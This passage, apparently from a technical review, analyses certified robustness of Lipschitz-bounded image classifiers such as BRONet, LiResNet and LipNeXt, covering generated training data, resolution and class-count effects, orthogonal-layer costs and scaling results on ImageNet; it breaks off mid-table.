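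They contrast this with ordinary training, citing a study by Azizi and colleagues in which adding too many generated images lowered test accuracy. Ordinary networks can easily fit hard images and benefit from them, so diluting those images with generated ones does harm.

The results for different mixtures fit the explanation that generated images help because they are easier. They also fit a simpler explanation, that more varied images help a network to generalise. Faster training on generated images is evidence that they are easier, but not that this is why they help.

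Altstidl and colleagues provide evidence for the simpler explanation. For each network trained without generated data, they measured the gap between its clean accuracy on training and test images. Networks with a larger gap gained more CRA from generated data, and the gap mostly disappeared once that data was added. If generated images mainly helped networks that were too weak to fit their training set, the largest gains should have come where the gap was small.

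One of their networks was SortNet, which limits changes in its output relative to the largest change in any pixel value. Dropout normally reduces overfitting, and removing it widened SortNet's gap from 4.2 to 12.9 points and lowered its CRA from 39.7% to 37.4%. With generated data, the version without dropout did better, reaching up to 41.8%. The generated images therefore acted as a regulariser, which a network that underfits wouldn't need.

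For LOT, the certified radii were distributed almost identically with and without generated data. The gain came mostly from classifying more new images correctly.

The scaling experiments by Prach and Lampert also favour the simpler explanation. Random subsets of CIFAR-10 contain the same share of hard images whatever their size, yet CRA rose by about 5 points each time the subset doubled, with no increase in computation. The number of distinct images therefore matters even when their average difficulty doesn't change. And a network that certifies 93% of its training images, including most of the hard ones, would gain little from having fewer hard images.

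Easier training images could still have a smaller benefit that has little to do with underfitting. Even if the network has plenty of capacity, memorising an outlier may distort the decision boundary around it and spoil the certificates of nearby test images.

Separating the explanations requires varying the difficulty of the images and the number of distinct images independently, while keeping the network, number of training steps and ratio of real to generated images fixed. One could train on either 50,000 or a million generated images from the same diffusion model, repeating the smaller set as needed, so that every batch contains the same share of easy images. The smaller set should give most of the 8.9-point gain on CIFAR-10 if the gain comes from easier images, but little of it if the gain comes from variety.

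A second comparison would set a million easy images against a million hard ones, with difficulty scored by a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 to avoid bringing in outside data. If Hu, Leino and colleagues' explanation is right, the easy set should give a clearly higher CRA. The hard images would have to be checked for wrong labels, since an image can score as hard only because it is mislabelled.

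In both comparisons, the researchers should report CRA on the original training photographs as well as on the test set. If the network trained without generated data already reaches nearly 100% CRA on the training photographs, it has enough capacity, so generated images can't be helping by making up for a shortage of it.

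## Why is ImageNet harder than the smaller datasets?

A shortage of images cannot fully explain the low CRA on ImageNet. The dataset has 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-100 and more than twice as many per class, yet BRONet certifies a slightly smaller share of its test images. Generated images raised BRONet's CRA at about the same rate on both datasets, roughly 2 points per doubling of the training set. When Lai and colleagues added 2 million generated images to ImageNet, CRA rose from 37.6% to 40.7%. On CIFAR-100, a million generated images raised it from 40.2% to 49.1%.

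ImageNet also differs from the smaller datasets in its resolution, its number of classes, its labels and the cost of training on it.

### The same radius demands less on larger images

Suppose we enlarge a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 by turning each pixel into a 7 × 7 block of identical pixels. Every value now occurs 49 times, so the sum of the squares grows 49-fold and the Euclidean length grows sevenfold. Perturbations of the image and distances between images also grow sevenfold. A perturbation of 36/255, the usual CIFAR radius, becomes 252/255, or about 0.99. A radius of 1 on ImageNet therefore corresponds to about 36/255 on CIFAR, while 36/255 on ImageNet corresponds to only about 5/255 on CIFAR.

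BRONet's results look different with this correction.

| Radius | Equivalent of the ImageNet radius at 32 × 32 | BRONet on ImageNet, CRA (%) | BRONet-L on CIFAR-100, CRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 5/255 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| 72/255 | 10/255 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| 108/255 | 15/255 | 19.6 | 20.3 |

The two CRA columns are nearly equal at every radius, although the perturbation per pixel is seven times smaller on ImageNet. BRONet certifies 19.6% of ImageNet images at a radius of 108/255. The equivalent radius on CIFAR-100 is 15/255, where its CRA must be above the 40.2% it reaches at a larger radius. For the same perturbation per pixel, CRA is therefore at least 20 points lower on ImageNet, though a BRONet trained for the larger radius would probably do somewhat better there.

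The correction also reverses the order of ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet. A radius of 36/255 on a 64-pixel image corresponds to 126/255 on a 224-pixel one. BRONet's CRA is 29.0% on Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255, but 19.6% on ImageNet even at the slightly easier radius of 108/255.

Real photographs contain detail that an enlarged image lacks. An attacker can use that detail, but a network can ignore it by averaging each 7 × 7 block of pixels. This shrinks a 224-pixel image to 32 pixels and makes every perturbation at least seven times smaller. If a 1-Lipschitz classifier then processes the small image and we multiply its scores by 7, the whole network is still 1-Lipschitz and its margins are seven times larger. The network therefore certifies a full-size ImageNet photograph at a radius of 1 whenever the classifier certifies the shrunken version at a radius of 1/7. So the number of pixels alone can't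 explain LiResNet's CRA of 14.2% at a radius of 1.

These comparisons assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1 on every dataset. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) state this range for their Lipschitz-bounded networks in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*. Hu, Zou and colleagues give the input sizes (32, 64 and 224 pixels) but no range. Writing the radius as 36/255 suggests the same range, since it counts steps of an 8-bit colour value. If a network instead received pixel values divided by their standard deviation (about 0.25), and ε applied to those rescaled values, the certificate would cover a perturbation only about a quarter as large.

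### From 100 classes to 1,000

Hu, Zou and colleagues tested the effect of the number of classes directly. They shuffled the 1,000 ImageNet classes and built ten subsets from the first 100, the first 200 and so on. On each subset they trained one LiResNet with the EMMA loss for ε = 1 and another with ordinary cross-entropy and no robustness requirement.

When the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,000, the ordinary network lost about 10 points of accuracy, while the robust network lost about 30 points of both clean accuracy and CRA. LiResNet's CRA on all 1,000 classes is 14.2%, so its CRA on 100 classes would have been roughly 44%, close to what such networks reach on CIFAR-100 at the equivalent radius.

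A later result also supports this. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained a billion-parameter LipNeXt network on a random 400 of the classes and on all 1,000, again for ε = 1. CRA fell from 30.0% with 400 classes to 21.1% with 1,000, and clean accuracy fell from 51.7% to 40.2%.

Hu, Zou and colleagues suggest that ImageNet is harder because a certified classifier needs a gap between classes. Since certified images of different classes must be at least 2ε apart, the network has to keep a band of that width free of images between every pair of classes. With 100 classes there are 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. Having more boundaries makes it harder to keep all of them away from real photographs.

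The training images, at least, are far enough apart to leave room for these gaps. Two ImageNet photographs are typically more than 100 apart, while ε = 1 requires a gap of only 2, and adding classes doesn't reduce the radius that a 1-Lipschitz function can certify on separated images. So if the explanation is right, the difficulty must be in learning boundaries that are also far enough from new images.

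The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Each added class comes with about 1,300 training images, so the network trained on all 1,000 classes also had ten times as many images to fit, which would matter if it underfits. The classes also become more alike as more are added. ImageNet contains about 120 dog breeds, and a random set of 100 classes includes about 12 of them. A robust network that has lost fine detail may be able to distinguish 12 breeds but not 120.

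The two networks also started with different accuracies. A classifier that is right about half the time has many images on which two classes are almost tied, so adding new classes will change more of its answers than those of a classifier that is usually right by a wide margin. An ordinary network made equally inaccurate, for example by training it on blurred images, might also have lost more than 10 points.

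One could separate the effect of the number of classes from that of their similarity by relabelling the full dataset. Merging the 1,000 classes at random into 100 groups of ten would keep most similar breeds in different groups. Merging similar classes instead would remove the boundaries between them. If CRA rose much more with the second grouping, similarity would be the main problem.

### Wrong labels and crowded photographs

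Hu, Zou and colleagues say ImageNet's labels are another obstacle. Some photographs have the wrong label, and many show objects from several classes, although only one label counts as correct.

When a test image is mislabelled, any classifier that identifies it correctly is marked wrong. A mislabelled training image does more harm to a classifier that needs margins than to one that doesn't. An ordinary network can fit the wrong label by changing its prediction in a tiny region around the image. To fit it with a certified margin, a network has to give the wrong answer throughout a ball of radius ε. Its scores can only change gradually outside the ball, so fitting the wrong label also reduces the margins of similar images with correct labels.

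Label errors are a poor explanation for why Lipschitz-bounded networks do worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that about 6% of the labels are wrong in both datasets' evaluation sets, compared with about 0.5% for CIFAR-10. Label errors may therefore contribute a few percentage points to the drop in accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

ImageNet photographs show several objects more often than CIFAR images, which mostly show one. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network is given a photo of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and it scores "keyboard" at 0.50, "mouse" at 0.45 and every other class at most 0.05. If the label is "keyboard", the prediction is correct, but the margin is 0.05 and the certified radius only 0.035. To certify the image at 36/255, training would have to push the "mouse" score down to 0.30, even though there is a mouse in the picture.

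Hu, Zou and colleagues mention two ways of avoiding this conflict. One is robust top-k accuracy, which requires only that the correct class stay among the k highest scores. In the example, both objects lead every other class by at least 0.40, so no perturbation below 0.28 can remove either from the top two. Hu, Zou and colleagues don't report how much crowded photographs lower CRA under the usual rule, but scoring existing networks by the top-k rule would give an estimate.

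The other is segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, so the keyboard and the mouse no longer compete for one label. Massena and colleagues built a Lipschitz-bounded segmentation network for Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, at 1024 × 1024 pixels. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a perturbation of size ε can move the full list of pixel scores by at most ε, so an attacker has to share one perturbation budget among the pixels. Changing the predicted classes of two pixels with certified radii of 0.06 and 0.08 takes a perturbation of at least √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. Massena and colleagues add up the squared radii, smallest first, to get an upper limit on the number of pixels whose predicted class can change.

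At least 77.3% of pixels were certified to stay correct at ε = 0.17, in about 0.1 seconds per image. On images this large, however, 0.17 corresponds to little more than 1/255 at CIFAR size. This shows that certification is practical on large images, but with much weaker protection than on CIFAR.

### Why orthogonal convolutions are expensive

Networks with Cayley, BCOP or SOC layers were hard to train on ImageNet in practice because they did not easily fit into memory with 224-pixel images. When they introduced LiResNet, Hu, Zou and colleagues saw no theoretical reason why other Lipschitz methods could not train on ImageNet.

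For a dense layer, the formulas that produce an orthogonal matrix take little enough computation to be practical, and the program can store the finished matrix after training. A convolution has to preserve length as it slides across the whole image. Most of the formulas contain an inverse or a square root, and the inverse of a small convolution is generally not a small convolution. In the Fourier domain the problem splits into one small matrix per frequency, but Brau and colleagues point out that converting the result back gives a kernel as large as the image. The network therefore has to apply the layer in the Fourier domain, transforming the data there and back, even after training.

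The number of frequencies equals the number of pixels. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 channels has 36,864 weights, but making it orthogonal this way takes about 4 million complex numbers on a 32-pixel grid and about 206 million on a 224-pixel grid. Using a symmetry of the Fourier transform halves both figures. LOT also runs Newton's method at every frequency, and its inventors recommend 64-bit precision. Based on the operation counts of Lai and colleagues, each Newton step in a layer with 512 channels takes nearly as many operations as an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution of a batch of 256 images.

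SOC works in the image domain but replaces one convolution with a series of them, one for each term of the exponential. Training needs correspondingly more computation and must keep all the intermediate results in memory. Brau and colleagues note that the program can't store a finished SOC kernel, so it has to compute the series again for every prediction, which makes predictions slower too.

LiResNet avoids these problems. Power iteration adds only a few convolutions to each training step, and the first layer reduces the image to a grid no larger than the one used for CIFAR. This reduction doesn't have to discard any information, because each 14 × 14 patch of the photograph contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values and the ImageNet network has 588 channels.

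### Precision and training time

Modern graphics processors are much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson found that LiResNet occasionally overflowed on ImageNet with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, so they had to train it with 32-bit numbers. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which have two parts. According to Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, the main training frameworks support complex numbers only in a form that uses about as much memory and computation as 64-bit numbers.

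On eight H100 GPUs, one pass through ImageNet took 5.3 minutes with LiResNet and 10.5 minutes with BRONet. A billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes, though it has more than ten times as many parameters as BRONet. LipNeXt uses neither power iteration nor Fourier transforms, and it trains in bfloat16.

These times are not prohibitive. At 5.3 minutes per pass, the 400 epochs that Hu, Zou and colleagues used for ImageNet take about 35 hours. But robust training benefits from long schedules, and the 3,000 epochs that Prach and Lampert usually ran on CIFAR-10 would take 11 days on ImageNet with LiResNet and 22 days with BRONet, for a single setting of the loss and the architecture. Training time therefore explains why ImageNet results came late and why researchers have tuned these networks less, but it is harder to say how many points of CRA the networks have lost as a result.

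### Comparing layers at equal cost

If compute is the limit, a layer that needs less of it may do better than a more expressive one because it allows a larger network or longer training. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) measured the memory use, speed and CRA of the layers available at the time, with the same training time for each. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) concludes from that comparison that CRA depends on network size and training duration, and that slow layers do worse in practice because they get less training. The comparison does not include several newer designs, including BRO and LipNeXt.

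Lai and colleagues later compared layers under a memory limit. They swapped the convolutions in one LiResNet architecture and removed layers when the network no longer fit in memory. All the networks used generated data.

| Convolution | Layers in the backbone | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 CRA at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| Cayley | 6 | 61.1 | 48.7 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 59.4 | 47.4 |
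| SLL | 12 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| SOC | 12 | 60.9 | 48.9 |
| Norm penalty, as in LiResNet | 12 | 61.1 | 48.9 |
| BRO | 12 | 61.6 | 49.1 |

LOT used so much memory that only two layers fit, yet its CRA was just 1.5 points below that of BRO with twelve layers. So on small images, the choice of layer matters little even when memory is scarce. Memory becomes a more severe limit as images grow. In another test by Lai and colleagues, a ten-layer LOT network trained at three widths on CIFAR-100, but the two wider networks ran out of memory on the 64-pixel images of Tiny-ImageNet.

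### Adaptive orthogonal convolution

Boissin and colleagues designed adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) to remove the dependence on image size. It builds on BCOP, which merges its building blocks into one ordinary convolution kernel. Computing that kernel takes the same time for any image size, and after training the layer works like any other convolution.

BCOP handled strides inefficiently. Ordinary networks shrink an image by moving the kernel two pixels at a time, but BCOP networks relied on invertible downsampling, which quadruples the number of input channels. The computation needed for orthogonalisation grows with the cube of the number of channels, so Boissin and colleagues put the slowdown at s⁶ for a stride of s, or 64-fold for a stride of 2.

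AOC uses a simpler construction for strides, which reshapes the kernel into a matrix and makes that matrix orthogonal. This doesn't generally give an orthogonal convolution. But when the kernel is exactly as wide as the stride, each value enters only one patch, so the convolution preserves length if the matrix does. AOC applies a BCOP kernel without a stride, followed by one of these patch kernels with the stride, after merging the two into a single kernel. For instance, a 3 × 3 convolution with a stride of 2 combines two 2 × 2 kernels. The number of channels between them has to be chosen so that both preserve length in the same direction, because otherwise their product may not be orthogonal.

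Boissin and colleagues measured the cost on a ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, with 224-pixel images in batches of 128.

| Convolution | Training time (ms) | Training memory (GB) | Prediction time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 137 | 4.7 | 50 |
| AOC | 239 | 5.3 | 53 |
| BCOP | 389 | 8.6 | 62 |
| Cayley | 584 | 19.0 | 247 |
| SOC | 664 | 12.8 | 429 |

The program constructs the AOC kernels once per training step, whatever the batch size, so the relative slowdown shrinks as batches grow. With 512 images per batch, AOC was only 13% slower than the ordinary network.

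The more efficient layer did not produce a better certified network. A 53-million-parameter AOC network trained for robustness reached 42.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 26.3% CRA at 36/255, almost 9 points below LiResNet's CRA. The recipes differ too much to attribute this gap to the layer. When Boissin and colleagues used AOC in the LiResNet recipe on CIFAR-10, with generated data, CRA was 75.0%, about 3 points below the best LiResNet.

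They also trained an ImageNet network of the same size with loss settings that favour accuracy. It reached 68.2% clean accuracy and zero CRA. Its clean accuracy is about 8 points below a standard ResNet-50's and 26 points above the robust network's, so training for large margins accounts for about three quarters of the robust network's 34-point gap to the ResNet-50. Norm-bounded layers can therefore separate a thousand classes much better than the clean accuracy of certified networks suggests. Prach and Lampert had found on CIFAR-10 that a 1-Lipschitz network can nearly match an ordinary one when the loss does not reward a margin, and this result extends much of that finding to ImageNet.

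## Do larger models close the gap?

The Lipschitz-bounded networks with the best ImageNet results up to 2025 had fewer than 100 million parameters. A much larger network might separate a thousand classes with useful margins, but experiments before 2026 gave little reason to expect this.

The most discouraging comparison comes from Wang and Manchester, who set their Sandwich network against SLL networks of different sizes.

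| Network | Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | CRA at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL Small | Tiny-ImageNet | 167M | 26.6 | 19.5 |
| SLL X-Large | Tiny-ImageNet | 1.1B | 32.1 | 23.0 |
| Sandwich | Tiny-ImageNet | 39M | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| SLL Small | CIFAR-100 | 41M | 44.9 | 34.7 |
| SLL X-Large | CIFAR-100 | 236M | 46.5 | 36.5 |
| Sandwich | CIFAR-100 | 26M | 46.3 | 35.3 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the Sandwich network beat an SLL network with 28 times as many parameters, but on CIFAR-100 the largest SLL network led by 1.2 points. SLL improved with size on both datasets, by about 1.3 points per doubling of the parameters on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. Scaling to a billion parameters helped SLL, but on Tiny-ImageNet a better design helped more with far fewer parameters.

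Lai and colleagues found smaller effects when they varied the depth and width of a light convolutional network with BRO layers. Going from 5 to 20 layers raised CRA by at most 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and made almost no difference on Tiny-ImageNet. Doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the weights, added 0.8 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-100.

They also varied the number of free parameters in each BRO layer while keeping the layer's size fixed. A BRO layer computes its m × m weight matrix from a narrower matrix V with n columns, so raising n from m/8 to 3m/4 gives it six times as many free parameters. This changed CRA from 39.2% to 39.5% in one CIFAR-100 network and from 40.2% to 39.8% in a wider one. A parameter count can therefore grow a lot without adding useful capacity.

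### Training on orthogonal matrices directly

LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, ICLR 2026) has up to 2 billion parameters. Its designers think orthogonal matrices make tight Lipschitz bounds possible but are also the main obstacle to larger networks. Most earlier designs compute each orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained one at every training step. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrices directly and modifies the optimiser to keep them orthogonal.

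An ordinary training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient G from a weight matrix X, and the result is no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt rotates X instead. Leaving out constant factors, it computes

A = −η · (XᵀG − GᵀX),

where η is the learning rate, and replaces X with X · exp(A). Since A is skew-symmetric, exp(A) is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal too. For a small η, this is almost the same as the ordinary step without the part that would break orthogonality.

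LipNeXt uses a version of Adam, a standard optimiser that averages recent gradients and rescales each entry. The paper's pseudocode omits the operation that makes A skew-symmetric, but working code needs it because exp(A) is generally not orthogonal otherwise.

The exact exponential of a large matrix takes a lot of computation. SOC avoids it by cutting the series off, but it has to exponentiate a whole layer's weights and therefore needs several terms. In LipNeXt, A is only the change from one training step, and large networks use learning rates of around 0.001. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson choose the number of terms by the size of A, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

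- below 0.05: I + A + A²/2
- from 0.05 to 0.25: one more term, A³/6
- from 0.25 to 1: another term, A⁴/24
- 1 or more: the exact exponential

The extra work is estimated at no more than five matrix multiplications per update. The forward pass only multiplies by the stored matrices, with no orthogonalisation.

Cutting the series off introduces a small error that can be calculated exactly. A skew-symmetric matrix describes rotations in separate planes. For a rotation by an angle a, the shortest version of the series multiplies lengths by √(1 + a⁴/4), or about 1 + a⁴/8. Below the limit of 0.05, no angle exceeds 0.036, so one step stretches vectors by at most about two parts in ten million. Over a thousand steps, this could add up to 0.02%. The error is tiny, but it is in the unsafe direction because stretching makes the certified radii too large.

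To remove the error, the program computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ after each pass through the training data and replaces X with UVᵀ. This sets every singular value back to 1 and gives the orthogonal matrix closest to X. The decomposition is slow, but doing it once per pass adds little to the total training time.

LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, which steadies training by resetting the weights every K steps to the midpoint between their current values and their values K steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal (the average of I and −I is zero), so LipNeXt instead adds up the last K values of A and applies half of the total rotation to the earlier matrix. This is close to the true midpoint because the order of small rotations barely affects the result.

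### Shifts in place of convolutions

The optimiser works on square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no method that updates a convolution kernel directly while keeping the convolution 1-Lipschitz. Like LipShiFT, LipNeXt avoids this problem by using fixed shifts.

The network represents an image as a grid of positions, each with C channels. It shifts a sixteenth of the channels one position left, another sixteenth right, another up and another down, and leaves the remaining three quarters in place. Values that leave the grid on one side come back on the other, so the shift preserves length exactly.

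A full LipNeXt block computes

σ( M Rᵀ S(R(x + p)) + b ),

where S is the shift, R and M are orthogonal C × C matrices, σ is the activation, b is a bias and p is a learned number for each position, which tells the network where in the image it is. Because R mixes the channels before the shift and Rᵀ reverses the mixing afterwards, the network can learn which combinations of channels to move. Without the shift, R and Rᵀ would cancel.

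Each block has about 2C² parameters, where C is the number of channels. With 32 blocks and 1,024 channels, this gives the 64 million parameters listed for the network. Increasing the width to 2,048 channels gives 256 million, and 4,096 channels give about a billion.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson justify the shift with a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel at a time. They state that if such a convolution wraps around the edges, it preserves length only when its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

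A short argument proves this when the kernel is small compared with the image. If a convolution preserves length, applying it and then its transpose returns the original image. This means that if we lay a shifted copy of the kernel over the original, multiply the entries that overlap and add the products, the total must be 1 without a shift and 0 for every other shift. If the kernel had more than one nonzero entry, we could shift the copy so that its first nonzero entry, in reading order, landed on the last nonzero entry of the original. No other nonzero entries would overlap, so the total would be the product of those two entries, which isn't zero. The kernel can therefore have only one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1.

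For a k × k kernel, the argument works if each side of the image has at least 2k − 1 positions. On a smaller image, the copy can wrap around and create further overlaps that cancel the product. On a ring of four pixels, the kernel (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 preserves length although all its entries are nonzero. With a shift of one, for instance, the products are 1/4, 1/4, −1/4 and −1/4, which sum to zero.

The theorem in the paper doesn't state this condition, and its proof has a gap. The proof shows that the squares of the entries add up to 1 and that the entries add up to 1 or −1, then concludes that only one entry can be nonzero. But 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also satisfy both equations. The theorem holds for practical purposes, since a 3 × 3 kernel needs only a 5 × 5 grid, and LipNeXt follows the layout of LiResNet, whose grid is 16 × 16.

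The theorem doesn't apply to convolutions that mix channels, such as BCOP's, which can preserve length with many nonzero entries. LipNeXt's own combination RᵀSR, when multiplied out, is an orthogonal convolution of this kind, with a kernel that covers a position and its four neighbours. LipNeXt is "convolution-free" in the sense that it never learns or stores such a kernel.

### What each part contributes

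LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Changing β makes the network more or less nonlinear, and the default is 0.75. With β = 0.5, β-Abs can represent the same functions as MinMax, because MinMax is an absolute value between two rotations. Prach and Lampert's proof that absolute-value networks cannot represent a certain zigzag function therefore also applies to LipNeXt's activation.

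After the last block, LipNeXt takes the Euclidean length of each channel's values over the whole grid. This operation is 1-Lipschitz and replaces the convolution and dense layer in LiResNet's neck.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson tested the main choices on the 256-million-parameter network.

| Change to LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 CRA (%) | CIFAR-100 CRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 44.1 |
| No shift | 53.6 | 32.0 |
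| Shift all channels | 67.4 | 39.1 |
| No periodic correction | 72.3 | 43.3 |
| No Lookahead | 72.4 | 43.5 |
| No learned position values | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| Zeros at the edges instead of wrapping around | 72.6 | 43.7 |
| β-Abs with β = 0.5 | 72.9 | 43.8 |
| MinMax | 72.7 | 43.5 |
| Absolute value of every channel | 72.5 | 43.2 |

Only the shift makes a large difference. Without it, the blocks cannot exchange information between positions, yet the network still certifies 32.0% of the CIFAR-100 test images, more than the Cayley network of 2021. Shifting every channel also hurts performance, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson suspect that this discards information about where features were.

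Each of the other choices makes less than a point of difference on CIFAR-100. MinMax and β = 0.5 have the same expressive power but differ by 0.3 points, so a difference of that size is weak evidence about what a network can represent.

### Results on the smaller datasets

LipNeXt trains with the EMMA loss and, unless stated otherwise, without generated data. The table compares it with BRONet, the previous leader.

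| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | CRA at 36/255 (%) | CRA at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 54.3 | 40.2 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3 | 41.3 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |
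| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | 41.2 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5 | 32.0 | 15.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |

LipNeXt's results let us separate the effects of design and size. At about the same size, LipNeXt's CRA at 36/255 is 0.6 points higher than BRONet's on CIFAR-10, 1.1 higher on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 higher on Tiny-ImageNet. Quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters adds another 2.0, 2.8 and 3.0 points, respectively.

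LipNeXt gains 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 per doubling of parameters, compared with about 0.3 for LiResNet's backbone before it levelled off. LipNeXt therefore seems to benefit more from additional parameters, although two model sizes are not enough to show how long this continues.

The gains shrink at larger radii. At 108/255, the larger network gains only 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and loses 2.6 on CIFAR-10.

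### Results on ImageNet

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained separate ImageNet networks for the two usual radii. BRONet has no published result at ε = 1. The table uses Hu, Hu and Fredrikson's parameter count for LiResNet, which is lower than the count in the original LiResNet paper.

| Network on ImageNet | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / CRA, trained for 36/255 (%) | Clean / CRA, trained for ε = 1 (%) |
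|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | None | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | None | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86M | 2 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | None | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | None | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

These are the best certified results for a Lipschitz-bounded network on ImageNet at both radii. The 2-billion-parameter network also narrows the clean-accuracy gap with a standard ResNet-50 from about 27 points to 19.

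At ε = 1, the billion-parameter network's clean accuracy is 21 percentage points higher than LiResNet's, but its certified accuracy is only 7 points higher, so most of the newly correct images have no certificate at this radius. Some of the change in clean accuracy may come from the choice of training radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson capped it at 1.5 times the test radius, while the 2023 LiResNet used twice the test radius for its main results at 36/255, and a lower cap reduces clean accuracy less.

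A new design and twelve times as many parameters together raise CRA at 36/255 by 2.7 points over BRONet. Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters adds 0.9 points and doubles the training time per pass.

### The scaling experiments

To study size more systematically, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, again for ε = 1. In one series they kept 32 blocks and widened the network, and in another they kept 2,048 channels and added blocks. The network with 256 million parameters belongs to both series.

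| Parameters | Channels, with 32 blocks | CRA (%) | Blocks, with 2,048 channels | CRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | 1,024 | 22.9 | 8 | 22.4 |
| 128M | 1,456 | 24.5 | 16 | 24.7 |
| 256M | 2,048 | 26.2 | 32 | 26.2 |
| 512M | 2,896 | 28.2 | 64 | 26.9 |
| 1B | 4,096 | 30.0 | 128 | 26.8 |

Widening LipNeXt adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy for each doubling of the parameters, with no sign of slowing over a sixteenfold increase. Clean accuracy also rises, from 40.5% to 51.7%. These results are the best evidence for the claim that LipNeXt's gains don't saturate.

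Successive doublings of depth raise CRA by 2.3 points, then 1.5, then 0.7, and going from 64 to 128 blocks adds nothing. However, the paper reports two different results for the network with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels. Its CRA is 26.8% in the depth series but 28.9% in a third series, which compares networks of different shapes with a billion parameters each. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson don't explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, the last doubling still added 2 points, so it is uncertain whether the gains from depth stop at 64 blocks.

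In the third series, CRA stays between 28.6% and 30.0% as the network goes from 8 very wide blocks to 128 narrower ones, and it is highest at 32 blocks. At this size, changing the network's shape affects CRA less than doubling its parameters again would.

On all 1,000 classes, the only measured doubling, from 1 to 2 billion parameters, raises CRA by 1.3 points at ε = 1. That is fewer points than on 400 classes, but CRA is also lower on 1,000 classes. The relative increase is 6%, against 6 to 8% per doubling in the width series. The slowdown is clearer in clean accuracy, which rises by 0.8 points, compared with 2.3 to 3.2 per doubling on 400 classes.

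Even if the gains continue, increasing model size alone would close the gap slowly. Randomized smoothing certifies about 54% of ImageNet images at ε = 1. If every doubling raised CRA by 6% of its current value, LipNeXt would need about 15 more doublings to match that, which means tens of trillions of parameters. If each doubling instead added 1.3 points, it would need 24. Both estimates are unreliable because they extrapolate so far beyond the measured trend.

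### Is it the size or the design?

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report full ImageNet results only for LipNeXt models with at least a billion parameters, so the models they compare with BRONet and LiResNet differ from those networks in both size and design.

In the 400-class experiments at ε = 1, the 64-million-parameter network's CRA is 76% of the billion-parameter network's. If the same ratio holds for 1,000 classes, a 64-million-parameter LipNeXt would have a CRA of about 16%, two points above LiResNet. By this rough estimate, size would account for about 5 of the 7 points between LiResNet and the billion-parameter LipNeXt, and everything else that changed since 2023 would account for the other 2.

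There is no comparable series at 36/255. If the gain of 0.9 points also applied to earlier doublings, the small LipNeXt would have a CRA of about 37%, about the same as BRONet's. The new design's only advantage on ImageNet at that radius would then be that it makes large networks practical to train. Training the small network would settle the question with a fraction of the compute used for the large ones.

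The reverse experiment is missing as well. Training a billion-parameter BRONet or LiResNet on ImageNet's 1.28 million images would show whether older designs also benefit from size when they have more data. LiResNet's plateau appeared on CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet, which have at most 100,000 training images.

### What generated data adds

BRONet nearly matches the largest LipNeXt when it trains on additional data. Lai and colleagues filled half of each training batch with their 2 million generated images.

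| Network on ImageNet | CRA at 36/255, without → with generated data (%) | CRA at 108/255, without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with Cholesky dense layers | 35.3 → 38.4 | 16.9 → 18.9 |
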